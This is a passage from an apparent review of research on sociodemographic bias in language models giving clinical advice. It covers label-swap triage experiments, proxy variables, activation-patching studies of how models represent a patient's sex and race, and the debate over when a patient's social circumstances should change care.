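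Nine models then answered four questions about every version of each case: whether the case was urgent, how much testing the patient needed (from none to advanced imaging such as a CT scan), where treatment should take place (from home to intensive care), and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment. This produced 432,000 answers, one for each combination of case, version, model and question.

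To summarize each model, the researchers put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated how far the labeled groups were from the unlabeled control:

bias score = average over all labels of | mean answer with the label − mean answer without a label |

| Question | Lowest score | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Urgency | 0.7% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 2.3% (GPT-4o) |
| Testing | 0.3% (Gemma 2 9B) | 1.2% (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2 72B) |
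| Place of treatment | 1.0% (Gemma 2 27B) | 2.4% (Phi-3.5-mini) |
| Mental health assessment | 2.2% (Gemma 2 9B) | 25.0% (Qwen2 72B) |

Most of the advice hardly changed with the patient's description, but advice about mental health often did. In the case of a patient with back pain after lifting a heavy box, at least five of the nine models began recommending a mental health assessment when the patient was described as gay, bisexual, transgender or non-binary. At least five also did so when a 70-year-old with severe chest pain spreading to the back, who might have a torn aorta, was described as unhoused. Two physicians who reviewed such cases found no clinical reason for the assessments.

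The label "heterosexual" had the same effect in four of the paper's five examples, so part of the effect may come from mentioning sexuality at all. Emergency notes seldom mention it, and a reader may take its inclusion as a hint that it matters. Labels for sexual minorities still had a larger effect on average than "heterosexual" did.

Omar and colleagues also questioned GPT-4o about 40 of these recommendations. In 30 cases it cited the patient's social group, usually on the grounds that such patients are more vulnerable to mental illness and that doctors often miss it. It withdrew 20 of those 30 recommendations and 4 of the other 10. It may only have been agreeing with the person challenging it, so the withdrawals are weak evidence about why it made the recommendations.

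The final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. It tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 patient backgrounds, and produced more than 1.7 million outputs, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). Half of the cases were real and half synthetic, according to AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI*. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labeled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and no further testing more often for low-income patients. These differences did not match what doctors would recommend, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*.

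In the final version, some LGBTQIA+ labels led to a mental health assessment six to seven times as often as other groups' labels did, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. This multiple depends heavily on the baseline. If models recommend an assessment for 5% of other patients, a rise of 30 percentage points makes it seven times as common, but the same rise from a baseline of 30% only doubles it.

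### Income and housing compared with race and sexuality

The finding that models treat marginalized patients differently combines several patterns, which the next table separates using the first version's results for all nine models together. A dash means the paper reports no significant effect.

| Label | Urgency | Testing | Hospital admission | Mental health assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
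| Unhoused | More | – | More | More |
| Low income | – | Less | – | – |
| Middle income | – | – | Less | – |
| High income | – | More | – | – |
| Black | More | – | More | – |
| Arab or Middle Eastern | – | – | More | – |
| Gay, lesbian or bisexual | – | – | – | More |
| Transgender | More | – | More | More |

The unhoused and low-income labels had different effects, although both describe poverty. Models were more likely to rate unhoused patients as urgent and to recommend admitting them to hospital. For low-income patients, the only change was that models recommended fewer tests. The unhoused label's effects were more like those of the transgender label than those of the low-income label. The sexual orientation labels changed only the advice about mental health, while the racial labels changed urgency or admission.

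The effects also differ greatly in size. The labels that raised urgency raised it by only 1.5 to 1.8 points out of 100, while those that raised mental health assessments raised them by 2.5 to 32.2 points. Income had a moderate effect in some models. For high-income patients, Qwen2 72B raised its answer on the four-step testing scale by 0.22 steps on average, equivalent to moving about 22 patients in 100 up one step.

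The income result is harder to justify than the housing result. A doctor might admit someone who is unhoused and has nowhere to recover, but a high income is no reason to suspect a disease that only a scan would reveal. The models may have learned the pattern from real records, in which wealthier patients often get more tests.

### The same labels with bowel complaints and dizziness

Two later studies used almost the same design on narrower complaints, and Omar and Klang, who both worked on the emergency study, worked on these too. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's o1 to write 100 cases of patients with bowel complaints. Ten models answered four questions about a control version and 33 labeled versions of each case, for a total of 136,000 answers. The four questions were whether the condition was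 functional (the bowel works badly without visible disease) and whether the patient needed further tests, an endoscopy or a mental health referral.

Only the mental health question showed substantial and frequent differences. The researchers reported these differences as odds ratios, meaning the odds of a referral with the label divided by the odds without it.

| Label | Odds ratio for a mental health referral | 95% confidence interval |
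| --- | --- | --- |
| Black and unhoused | 1.63 | 1.33–1.99 |
| Black transgender woman | 1.50 | 1.23–1.84 |
| Low income | 1.49 | 1.21–1.82 |
| Unemployed | 1.48 | 1.21–1.81 |
| Black transgender man | 1.44 | 1.18–1.77 |

If the models refer 20% of unlabeled patients, an odds ratio of 1.49 means they refer about 27% of labeled patients, which is less than a 49% increase. Here, low income and unemployment had about the same effect as the transgender labels, although in the emergency cases low income had no significant effect on mental health advice.

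With dizziness, homelessness had the opposite effect. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 100 synthetic emergency cases, again with 33 labels and a control. They asked five yes-or-no questions ten times each, producing 2.04 million answers. In cases with an unclear diagnosis, the models recommended a mental health referral 7.7 percentage points less often for homeless patients than for unlabeled ones, and 12.2 points less often for Black transgender women. They recommended brain imaging 4.0 points more often for low-income patients.

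A simple association between homelessness and mental illness, which would lead models to refer more homeless patients, does not easily explain these results. Differences in how often models refer unlabeled patients might explain part of the contrast. Hardly anyone who hurts his back lifting a box needs a mental health assessment, so a label can only raise the rate. Anxiety is a common cause of dizziness, so models may refer many unlabeled dizzy patients, which leaves room for the rate to fall. But doctors also often consider stress in patients with bowel complaints, and the rate rose in those cases. The studies also used different models, and nobody has run one set of models on all three sets of cases.

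Tessler and colleagues found smaller differences when the case contained clearer diagnostic information. This fits the idea that a model relies on a social label when it has little other information, as Huang and colleagues suggested for judgmental notes about possible fibromyalgia. Tests built from clear-cut exam cases may therefore underestimate the effect of labels in ordinary practice, where the diagnosis is often uncertain at first.

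### Insurance and income in Chinese models

In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describe a Chinese experiment that varied patients' insurance status, sex, ethnicity, education and income. They used 19 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* teaching collection and gave each characteristic one of two values, which produced 32 versions of each case. Three Chinese models (Qwen-turbo, Ernie-lite-8k and Baichuan2-turbo) each answered every version 25 times, for a total of 45,600 replies.

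The models recommended sending uninsured patients to another hospital 4.5 points more often than insured ones. The difference was significant in 16 of the 19 cases and came mainly from Qwen. Low income added only 0.8 points, and ethnic minority status added 1.1. Advanced imaging did not vary significantly with any of the five characteristics, whereas in the emergency study high-income patients got more scans.

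Liu and colleagues interpret the extra referrals as a possible refusal to treat, and connect them with hospitals' fear of unpaid bills. That is plausible, but their measure counts every recommendation to go elsewhere, so it can't distinguish turning an uninsured patient away from sending them to a hospital that would charge less.

Changing a patient characteristic also changed how highly the models ranked the correct diagnosis in 11 of the 19 cases, but no group consistently fared worse. The largest difference was for a patient with a panic attack. Qwen put the correct diagnosis among its first three suggestions in 98.3% of replies when the patient had only been to primary school and in 30.8% when the patient had been to university. It may have been more accurate for the less educated patient only because it associates panic with less education. That association could do harm if a heart attack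 caused the same symptoms.

### Triage of patients whose outcomes are known

In all these experiments, the patients are fictional or the right answer depends on someone's judgment. Jarrett and colleagues instead used real emergency records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in a study published in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), they paired patients who looked about equally ill on arrival and asked three open models which patient in each pair was more likely to deteriorate and should be treated first. With neutral clinical information, all three models picked the patient who later got worse much more often than chance.

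The researchers then added one detail to that patient's summary and counted how often the model switched to the other patient. In *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, Alexander (2026) reports 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a frequent user of the emergency department did harm most consistently, causing harmful switches in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies caused them in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance status did not consistently cause them.

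The researchers also compared neutral and stigmatizing wording, and the stigmatizing wording did more harm every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 points. Both versions add a phrase to the record, so the extra phrase alone can't explain the difference. But the versions also differ in the facts they state. One pair contrasts "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". Heroin taken today could explain a patient's drowsiness or raise the suspicion of an infection, so a triage nurse would want to know about it however it was worded.

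The real outcomes do not show whether the frequent-visitor label should affect a patient's priority, because they come from the actual patients, who may never have made 17 visits in a year. Suppose that frequent visitors are less likely to deteriorate than other patients who look equally ill. A model that lowered their priority would be right on average, but it would still fail this test, because the researchers added the label only to patients they knew would get worse. To find out whether the label should count, they would have to compare real frequent visitors with other patients.

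Even so, this experiment is the best evidence that a label can lower a seriously ill patient's priority. The lack of a consistent insurance effect is also more informative here than it would be in invented cases.

### More care, less care or no change

The direction of an effect depends on the complaint and the question as well as the label.

| Cases | Unhoused patient | Low-income patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
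| Emergency cases, first version | More urgent, more admissions, more mental health assessments | Less testing |
| Bowel complaints | More mental health referrals | More mental health referrals |
| Dizziness | Fewer mental health referrals | More brain imaging |
| Teaching cases, Chinese models | Not tested | Slightly more referrals to other hospitals, no difference in imaging |

A single correction, such as always raising the priority of poor patients, would therefore make some of these errors worse. Labels that lead to more care can also do harm. An unneeded psychiatric assessment takes time and may lead the next doctor to mistake a physical complaint for a psychiatric one, and an unneeded admission uses a bed that someone else may need.

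### Baselines and chance differences

Most of these studies compare a labeled patient with an unlabeled one, but a model may not treat the unlabeled patient as an average person. If the model's default is a housed, middle-income man, adding "middle income" should change its answer little and adding "unhoused" should change it a lot, even though neither label adds a symptom. The unlabeled version also has fewer words. Comparing opposite labels, such as high and low income, avoids both problems. Another useful control would be a label with no medical or social meaning, such as "left-handed", to measure how much any added label changes the answer.

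The studies also handled random variation between runs differently.

| Cases | Models | Cases tested | Versions of each case | Answers per model, version and question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency, first version | 9 | 500 | 24 | 1 |
| Bowel complaints | 10 | 100 | 34 | 1 |
| Dizziness | 12 | 100 | 34 | 10 |
| Teaching cases, Chinese models | 3 | 19 | 32 | 25 |

In the first version of the emergency study, Omar and colleagues used the models' default settings, which normally leave some randomness in the answers, and asked each question once. Suppose a perfectly fair model changes its yes-or-no answer 10% of the time when given the same text twice, equally often in each direction. Over 500 cases, its average for a labeled group would differ from its average for the control by about 1.1 points. The bias score counts only the size of each difference, so chance differences don't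 cancel out, and the fair model would score about 1.1% instead of zero.

The 10% is invented, but it illustrates that most of the scores for urgency, testing and place of treatment are too close to ordinary variation to rank the models by fairness. The mental health scores of 20% or more far exceed that variation. Combining the nine models reduces the noise, so the small average effects on urgency may still be real. But with 23 labels and the usual 5% threshold, about one label per question should appear significant by chance. The final version corrected for this, and its main differences remained.

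As with the judgmental notes, repeating a question does not add patients, and the 2.04 million answers about dizziness come from just 100 invented patients. Adding cases usually improves an estimate of a label's average effect more than adding repeats does. But repeats are essential for showing that a label changes the advice for a particular patient, because a single change could be random. Liu and colleagues could report results case by case because they had 1,200 replies for each insurance status in every case.

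### Facts that stand in for other facts

A model can also respond to what a social fact suggests about a patient, and researchers call a fact that works this way a proxy. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) tested 32 proxies, including insurance, living situation and means of arrival, by adding a favorable or an unfavorable sentence to 220 real emergency records. GPT-4o mini then assigned each record one of the five levels of the Emergency Severity Index. For about three-quarters of the proxies, the average level differed significantly between the favorable and unfavorable versions.

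A proxy such as arrival by ambulance can produce a racial difference without any mention of race. GPT-4o mini treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of greater urgency. In the hospital's data, among patients whom nurses had given the same urgency level, White patients were more likely than Black patients to arrive by ambulance. A model that gives priority to ambulance arrivals would therefore favor White patients on average, and a test that swapped only the racial label would miss this difference.

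Some of the paired sentences contain medical information, though, which makes them weaker tests of prejudice than a bare label. The unfavorable insurance sentence is "The patient is uninsured and reports delaying care due to cost concerns", and a delay can make an illness more dangerous. The unfavorable living situation is an assisted facility, which suggests frailty.

For other proxies, the favorable and unfavorable sentences moved the urgency level in the same direction. Zhang concludes that the model reacts to certain words without understanding them. The model may instead react to any added sentence of that kind, just as the label "heterosexual" led to more mental health assessments.

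Models sometimes infer a trait that the record does not state. In *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026) studied this using social histories from 958 French hospital notes. They removed the grammatical signs of gender, for example by listing both the masculine and feminine words for "nurse". Nine models then guessed each patient's gender from facts such as occupation, marital status and alcohol use, on a scale from 1 (female) to 7 (male), with 4 meaning uncertain.

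Most models associated manual work with men (odds ratios from 1.36 to 17.64) and clerical and service jobs with women (1.58 to 7.97). They also associated tobacco, alcohol and retirement with men, and being a student with women. Nine college-aged volunteers who read 100 of the records made many of the same associations, although four mostly chose neutral answers.

Ngo and colleagues measured each model's bias by its distance from the neutral answer:

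bias = ± √( Σ (guess − 4)² / n )

The sign shows whether the guesses lean male or female overall, and n is the number of patients. Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.25 and the larger Llama 3.3 70B scored 1.65, out of a maximum of 3. A model could score 3 by guessing every patient's gender correctly and with full confidence, so the score measures how readily a model guesses gender from social facts, regardless of accuracy. A correct guess can still do harm if the model uses it in place of the patient's symptoms, but this experiment did not include diagnosis or treatment decisions.

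### Drinking, smoking and invented drug use

A model can also write a false social fact into the record. Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, asked models to read the social history in hospital notes and report whether the patient currently used drugs, had used them in the past, or had done neither. They counted false positives, where the model reported drug use for a note with no documented drug use. The rates below are for Llama 3.1 70B without examples in the prompt.

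| Patient's history | False reports of drug use |
| --- | --- |
| Drinks or used to drink | 66.2% |
| No known drinking | 28.8% |
| Smokes or used to smoke | 61.1% |
| No known smoking | 29.8% |

With three examples to follow, the medical model Llama3-Med42-70B made the mistake for 66.9% of drinkers and 16.2% of nondrinkers. Qwen 72B made it about equally often for smokers (53.1%) and nonsmokers (53.2%), so the association isn't universal.

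To test whether mentions of alcohol caused the errors, Sakib and colleagues deleted them from the notes. The false-positive rate for Llama 3.1 70B fell from 66.2% to 55.2%. This is evidence that the mentions cause some of the errors, but the 11-point drop covers less than a third of the 37-point gap between drinkers and nondrinkers. Something else in the drinkers' notes must account for the rest. Their notes may more often mention smoking, for example, or discuss drugs to rule them out.

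Among drinkers, the same model falsely reported drug use for 71.2% of men and 53.7% of women. Judging from the percentages, that group included only 41 women, so the difference is barely larger than chance could produce. Sakib and colleagues describe the higher error rate for men as consistent, but Qwen 72B made the error more often for women.

Errors like these could spread from one model to another. One model might wrongly record drug use for a patient whose notes mention drinking, and a triage model might then give that patient a lower priority. Neither Sakib's nor Jarrett's team combined the two steps, but hospitals that use one model to summarize records for another could do so without noticing.

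### Social facts in combination

Real patients have many social characteristics at once, and the effect of one can depend on another. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, varied sex and age together and found a large interaction between them. The patient had a persistent headache, blurred vision, visual disturbances and morning nausea. Three models answered each version 30 times.

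| Model | Young women sent to the emergency room | Men of the same age |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7% | 66.7% |

At age 65, the difference between men and women disappeared in all three models. The models mostly diagnosed the young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, which is high pressure around the brain without a tumor or other known cause. This condition is most common in women of childbearing age, so the shift in diagnosis has a medical basis. But a tumor can cause the same symptoms and is dangerous to ignore, even when idiopathic intracranial hypertension is more likely. The models rated the symptoms as severe (7 to 9 out of 10) for both sexes.

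These differences are far too large to be random variation between runs, and they appear in newer models too. But they come from one set of symptoms, chosen because a well-known diagnosis depends on age and sex, so they can't show how often this happens across ordinary patients. *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025) also reports that sex and race act together in models' triage decisions.

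The evidence that race changes the effect of homelessness is weaker. In the ambiguous dizziness cases, the models referred homeless patients for mental health care 7.7 points less often than the control, and Black homeless patients 9.1 points less often. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so the racial label may have added nothing. In the bowel cases, unhoused patients of every race received more referrals. Levartovsky and colleagues did not systematically combine all their labels, and they warn that doing so might reveal patterns their study missed.

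The Chinese experiment included every combination of its five characteristics, but Liu and colleagues reported results for each one separately. Ngo and colleagues also left combinations for later work. So it remains unclear whether describing a patient as poor, uninsured and poorly educated changes a model's advice by the sum of the separate effects, by more, or by less.

### Where a model stores a patient's sex and race

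Swapping a patient's label shows only that the model's answer changed. To find out what happens inside a model, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, used activation patching on OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open model. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them in a series of layers. The researchers ran the model on the sentence "The patient is Male" and copied the activations for the last word. They pasted these over the activations for a disease name while the model was writing an invented case.

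Left alone, OLMo made 94% of its invented patients with multiple sclerosis women, compared with about 76% of real American patients. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, the figures were 98% and 64%. The researchers measured the effect of each patch with a score:

score = (p* − p) / (1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the model writes "Male" before the patch, and p* is the probability afterward. A rise from 6% to 53% gives a score of 0.5, because 53% is halfway between 6% and 100%.

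Patching layer 18, near the middle of the model, had the largest effect. When the researchers patched in the activations at double strength, every patient with multiple sclerosis or sarcoidosis became a man, while the rest of the medical history hardly changed in a sample case. At normal strength, the patch did not reliably change the patient's sex. The experiment therefore shows where a strong enough signal can override the patient's sex, but not that a single word in an ordinary note can do the same.

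Activations from the word "prostate" worked as well. They also changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about nurses, secretaries and other workers, so the model's association between a disease and a sex extends beyond medicine. Race was harder to change. It involved both early and middle layers, and patching several neighboring layers together worked better than patching one.

Ahsan and colleagues then applied the method to 1,000 hospital summaries of patients with anxiety, after replacing words that revealed the patient's sex. Giving the model male or female activations changed some of its answers about the risk of depression. In one example, the answer generated with female activations included the patient's eviction from her apartment as a reason for concern, while the answer generated with male activations reported no direct indication of risk. The eviction was in the record both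 times, so the effect of a social fact on the answer may depend on how the model represents the patient.

*Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) extends this kind of work to racial and ethnic cues that a text states or only implies, for example through language or place. The researchers found the information spread across many internal features, and the models differed in whether they emphasized geography, language, culture or history. Neither study looked for income, housing or insurance. A model might represent homelessness in one place, or only through separate associations with addiction, mental illness and exposure to cold. In the second case, removing one association could leave the others intact, and the word "unhoused" would still change the model's advice.

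## When social circumstances should change the advice

A model may prescribe a treatment that a homeless patient can't follow if it ignores his homelessness, or miss his disease if it overreacts to it. The label-swap experiments detect any change in the answer, but most can't separate useful changes from harmful ones because nobody specified in advance which answers should differ.

### One patient, four decisions

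Suppose a 34-year-old man comes to an emergency department in July after a day of vomiting. He is breathing fast, and blood tests show high sugar, too much acid, and ketones, which the body makes when it burns fat instead of sugar. He has type 1 diabetes, so he makes almost no insulin and has to inject it. In one version of the case he lives in an apartment, and in the other he has been sleeping in his car for a month and has no refrigerator.

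**Diagnosis.** He has diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid caused by too little insulin, and the blood tests establish this wherever he lives. The car is still evidence about the cause, because heat damages insulin and he may have injected every dose with insulin that no longer works. A doctor who doesn't know about the car might raise the dose, which could push his blood sugar dangerously low once he has fresh insulin.

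**Urgency.** The car is irrelevant here because ketoacidosis can kill him and he needs emergency treatment either way. It could matter in a milder case. If each man had slightly high blood sugar and no ketones, a doctor might send the one with the apartment home to keep checking his sugar, but hesitate to send the other away if he had nowhere to charge a phone and call for help.

**Treatment.** Both men get insulin and fluids in the hospital, and both need insulin afterward. Living in a car limits how one of them can store it. Most insulins keep for about four weeks at room temperature, but a parked car in July gets much hotter than that. He could collect a small supply at a time, carry it in a cooling pouch and leave the rest at a clinic. Tablets can't replace insulin in type 1 diabetes, so he can't switch to them, even though his circumstances favor a drug that needs no refrigerator.

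**Follow-up** depends most on where he lives. He may need a check within days at a place he can reach, and help finding somewhere to stay. *Homelessness response* reports that after California changed its law in 2019, hospitals there began asking patients whether they were homeless, documenting their discharge plans, and providing meals, clothes and referrals.

Nobody can sort social facts into relevant and irrelevant ones without naming the decision.

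### Plans that are right on paper

Researchers who study doctors call the failure to take such facts into account a contextual error. *A qualitative evaluation of the crucial attributes of contextual Information* defines it as a decision-making error caused by inattention to the patient's context. The paper credits Weiner and colleagues with dividing clinical decisions into two skills, biomedical decision-making, which means classifying the patient's condition, and contextual decision-making, which means applying what the doctor knows about the patient's social, financial, mental and physical situation. A doctor needs contextual decision-making to find out, for example, that a diabetic patient's blood sugar is rising because the relative who looks after him has fallen ill.

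The best way to catch such errors is to send actors with fixed scripts to doctors who don't know which patients are real. In the line of research behind *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, which covered 400 such visits, internists who overlooked clues that a problem had a social cause were more likely to order unnecessary tests and treatments, at a median excess cost of $231 per visit. Because the scripts were fixed, differences between patients can't explain this. Differences between doctors might, since a doctor who listens badly may also order too many tests for other reasons. Still, ignoring a patient's circumstances is evidently not a cautious default.

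Doctors can also notice a circumstance but mistake it for a preference. In *On paper it was a surgical success*, an interview study, medical specialists valued patient context, but many struggled to tell it apart from patient preference. A woman who declines an operation because she doesn't want a scar is expressing a preference. If she declines because nobody else can look after her husband while she is in the hospital, a social worker might be able to solve the problem, and a doctor who simply respects her choice has made a contextual error.

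Li, Reis and colleagues (2025), in *One Patient, Many Contexts*, apply the idea to medical AI. They describe contextual errors as outputs that look appropriate given the record but are wrong because context is missing or misunderstood. They attribute these errors to developers training a model in one setting and hospitals using it in another, and to training material that consists largely of general literature and benchmark questions, which leave out the complexity of real care. The paper makes its case by argument and does not report an experiment.

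In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical cases scored against detailed rubrics, 35% to 48% of leading models' errors came from neglecting or failing to integrate the patient's context, and another 22% to 32% came from applying guidelines too generally. Gaps in knowledge and invented facts each accounted for about 8% or less. But the context was mainly medical, such as a second disease or a reason to avoid a drug. A model that overlooks kidney failure when it picks a drug may well also overlook that a patient has no refrigerator, but the benchmark doesn't establish that.

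### How often clinicians use social facts

Bunce, Donovan and colleagues (2023), in *Patient-Reported Social Risks and Clinician Decision Making*, asked 38 clinicians at 21 American community health centers, which mostly serve poorer patients, what had influenced the care they gave. Nine were physicians, and nearly all the others were nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Short questionnaires appeared in the electronic record up to twice a day for three weeks, and the clinicians gave 610 usable answers about particular visits.

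Clinicians said the patient's social and economic conditions had influenced their care in 35% of visits, compared with 90% for clinical factors, 74% for the patient's preferences, and 55% for available resources, such as specialists or insurance rules. When social conditions influenced care, they had at least some influence on clinical decisions, such as the choice of drug, 82% of the time.

Only 26 answers described what had changed:

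| Change in care | Answers |
| --- | --- |
| Referral to free or low-cost clinical services | 8 |
| Case management or home health care | 4 |
| Different follow-up schedule | 4 |
| Different medication order because of cost or lack of insurance | 3 |
| Considered mental health as a cause or complication of the symptoms | 3 |
| Could not help because the clinic lacked the resources | 2 |

Nearly all of these concern treatment and follow-up. The exception is mental health, where clinicians used a social fact as evidence about disease. Models do this too when they recommend more mental health assessments for unhoused patients. This inference is reasonable for some patients but a stereotype for others, and counting recommendations doesn't separate the two cases.

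Bunce and colleagues use the terms "assistance" and "adjustment," which come from a 2019 report by the US National Academies. Assistance means connecting the patient with help, such as a housing service, and adjustment means adapting the medical care itself. The man in the car needs both an adjustment, in the form of a cooling pouch for the coming week, and assistance finding an apartment, which would solve the problem.

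The 35% is probably high even for clinics like these, because the researchers picked the clinicians at each clinic who had the most patients with recorded social screening. The figure is also self-reported, and it doesn't measure how often social facts *should* influence care. The clinicians used them in 56% of visits by uninsured patients and 28% of visits by privately insured ones, which makes sense. They also used them more for men than for women (40% versus 31%), even after the researchers adjusted for insurance, language and other factors. Men's circumstances might have been worse in ways the data didn't capture, or the clinicians might have overlooked women's.

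In visits where social facts mattered, clinicians had learned them by talking with the patient 76% of the time, from already knowing the patient 64% of the time, and from the electronic record only 46% of the time. A model that relied on the record alone would have missed many of these facts.

### Do models adapt their plans?

Most research on language models and patients' social circumstances is about identifying those circumstances. Of the 83 studies in Rajwal and colleagues' review that reported performance figures, 64 were about extracting or classifying social information, and the reviewers found little evaluation of real-world use. Two recent experiments instead tested whether a model's care plan changes with the patient's situation.

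In *Profile-associated financial and access-related framing in LLM-generated pediatric asthma referral plans*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the case of a five-year-old boy with uncontrolled asthma. The models were GPT-5.3 Instant, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1 and Qwen 3.5 Plus. The researchers varied only the boy's name and his address, which was either Palo Alto, California, or Indianola, a small town in Mississippi. Each model wrote 20 referral plans for each of the four combinations, 560 in all. In the table, a navigator is a social worker, case manager or similar person who helps the family get care.

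| Name and address | Financial terms per 1,000 words | Mentions travel or distance | Recommends a navigator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liam, Palo Alto | 2.00 | 67.9% | 27.9% |
| DeShawn, Palo Alto | 2.94 | 67.1% | 45.7% |
| Liam, Indianola | 4.73 | 99.3% | 70.7% |
| DeShawn, Indianola | 5.54 | 100% | 77.9% |

Much of the models' adaptation to the address looks appropriate, since a family in Indianola probably has to travel farther to see a children's lung specialist. The effect of the name is harder to defend. Researchers use "DeShawn" to suggest a Black patient, and no one can tell from the name whether the family has insurance or a car, yet it raised the share of plans with a navigator by 18 percentage points in Palo Alto. The evidence for the name's effect is somewhat weaker than for the address's. When the researchers averaged the 20 repeats for each model and child, the name's effect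 on financial language was no longer statistically significant.

The prompt included nothing about money, insurance or transport, so the models' advice relied on guesses about circumstances that a clinician would ask about. If a guess is wrong, offering a patient navigator does little harm, but recommending a cheaper, less effective drug could do a lot.

Liu, Yang and colleagues also conclude that the models recognized barriers without putting practical help first, because 83% of plans offered no such help before turning to treatment. This finding is weak because the prompt required four headings in order, with the treatment plan third and "Environmental and Social Interventions" last, so a model that followed instructions would put most of the help after the treatment. The scoring program also counted phrases such as "inhaled corticosteroid" as the start of treatment, though a plan could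 use that phrase earlier just to describe what the boy was already taking.

In the other experiment, *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 wrote 9,600 nursing care plans for a single scenario, in which a heart patient insults a nurse after a failed attempt to insert a drip. The patient had one of 96 combinations of sex, age, income, education and residence. Plans for low-income patients were 10% less likely to include changes to the patient's surroundings, and plans for less educated patients were 10% more likely to involve the family. Plans for patients aged 65 and over included family support 62% more often than plans for the youngest group.

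Bai and colleagues count all these differences as bias. Some surely are, because a hospital can make a room calmer regardless of the patient's income. Involving an elderly patient's family may be sensible, though the scenario doesn't say whether he has any. Two senior nurses rated 500 of the plans and found them good overall (4.47 out of 5). They rated plans for urban patients slightly more complete and plans for rural patients slightly safer. Neither experiment specified beforehand which parts of the plan should differ and how, so both show that models respond to social descriptions but not whether they respond appropriately.

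### Should equal patients get equal answers?

Many researchers start from the position that an answer should not vary with the patient's social description. Choudhury and Saha hold that a system should act the same way whenever the clinical facts are identical. *MEDEQUALQA* (2025) applies the same idea to reasoning: its test changes only a patient's pronouns, and both the answer and the explanation should stay as they were. *Metric-Fair Prompting* (2025) states the principle mathematically, as a limit on how far apart the scores of two similar cases may be:

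|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

Here f is the model's score for an answer, d is the distance between the two cases in the respects that matter for the task, and L is a constant. If the cases are the same in all those respects, d is zero and the scores must match.

This position has advantages. A researcher can test it without deciding what good care for a poor patient looks like. It protects patients from stereotypes and incorrectly recorded social facts. It also helps keep adapting care from becoming rationing, in which a model learns to recommend the cheaper drug to poor patients and stops mentioning the better one.

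The opposing position is that the same prescription isn't equal care if only one of two patients can follow it. Li and colleagues argue that care plans must account for the patient's circumstances and the limits of the local health system. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) make the general case outside medicine in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. They found that 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models rewarded treating all groups alike, which they attribute partly to how easy it is to swap a group's name and check for a change.

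The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Choudhury and Saha accept that some context is clinically meaningful, and one of their prompts told models to ignore a patient's background "unless clinically relevant". *Metric-Fair Prompting* makes an exception for attributes that are directly relevant to the clinical task. They disagree only about d, the distance between two patients in the formula, which depends on the clinical question. Between the man in the apartment and the man in the car, d is zero when the question is whether he has ketoacidosis, but large when it is where he will keep his insulin.

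Who bears the risk of a mistake remains in dispute. An instruction to ignore background "unless clinically relevant" leaves the model to decide what is relevant, which is the judgment under test. Taking that decision away from the model also has drawbacks. Singh and colleagues had a model extract the clinical facts before answering and told it to remove any mention that the patient couldn't afford care, had no insurance or had delayed a visit because of cost. That filter suits an exam question with one fixed answer, but a clinic that used it to write discharge plans would delete the facts those plans most need.

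A workable compromise is to keep the medical goal fixed and let the means vary. Both men should end up with insulin that works. If there is a barrier, the model should first look for help that removes it. It should adjust the treatment only if that fails, and it should say so when the adjusted treatment is worse.

### A two-sided test

Wang and colleagues built a test in which some answers must differ between groups and others must not. One question concerns a clothing store that forbids headwear. American law generally requires an employer to accommodate a hijab but not a baseball cap, so a model that treats them alike is wrong. The suite has 16,000 questions, half of which call for a difference. For the questions that do, let A be the number of right answers, B the number that favor the wrong group and C the number that treat the groups alike. For the questions that don't, D and E count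 the answers that favor one group or the other. The two scores are:

difference awareness = A / (A + B + C)

contextual awareness = A / (A + D + E)

Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on older fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on tests of difference awareness and contextual awareness. Across ten models from 2024, the more capable ones had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling models to be unbiased usually lowered difference awareness, while telling them to notice differences raised it but lowered contextual awareness. None of the questions were medical, so these results only suggest that a model tuned to pass label-swap tests could get worse at adapting care.

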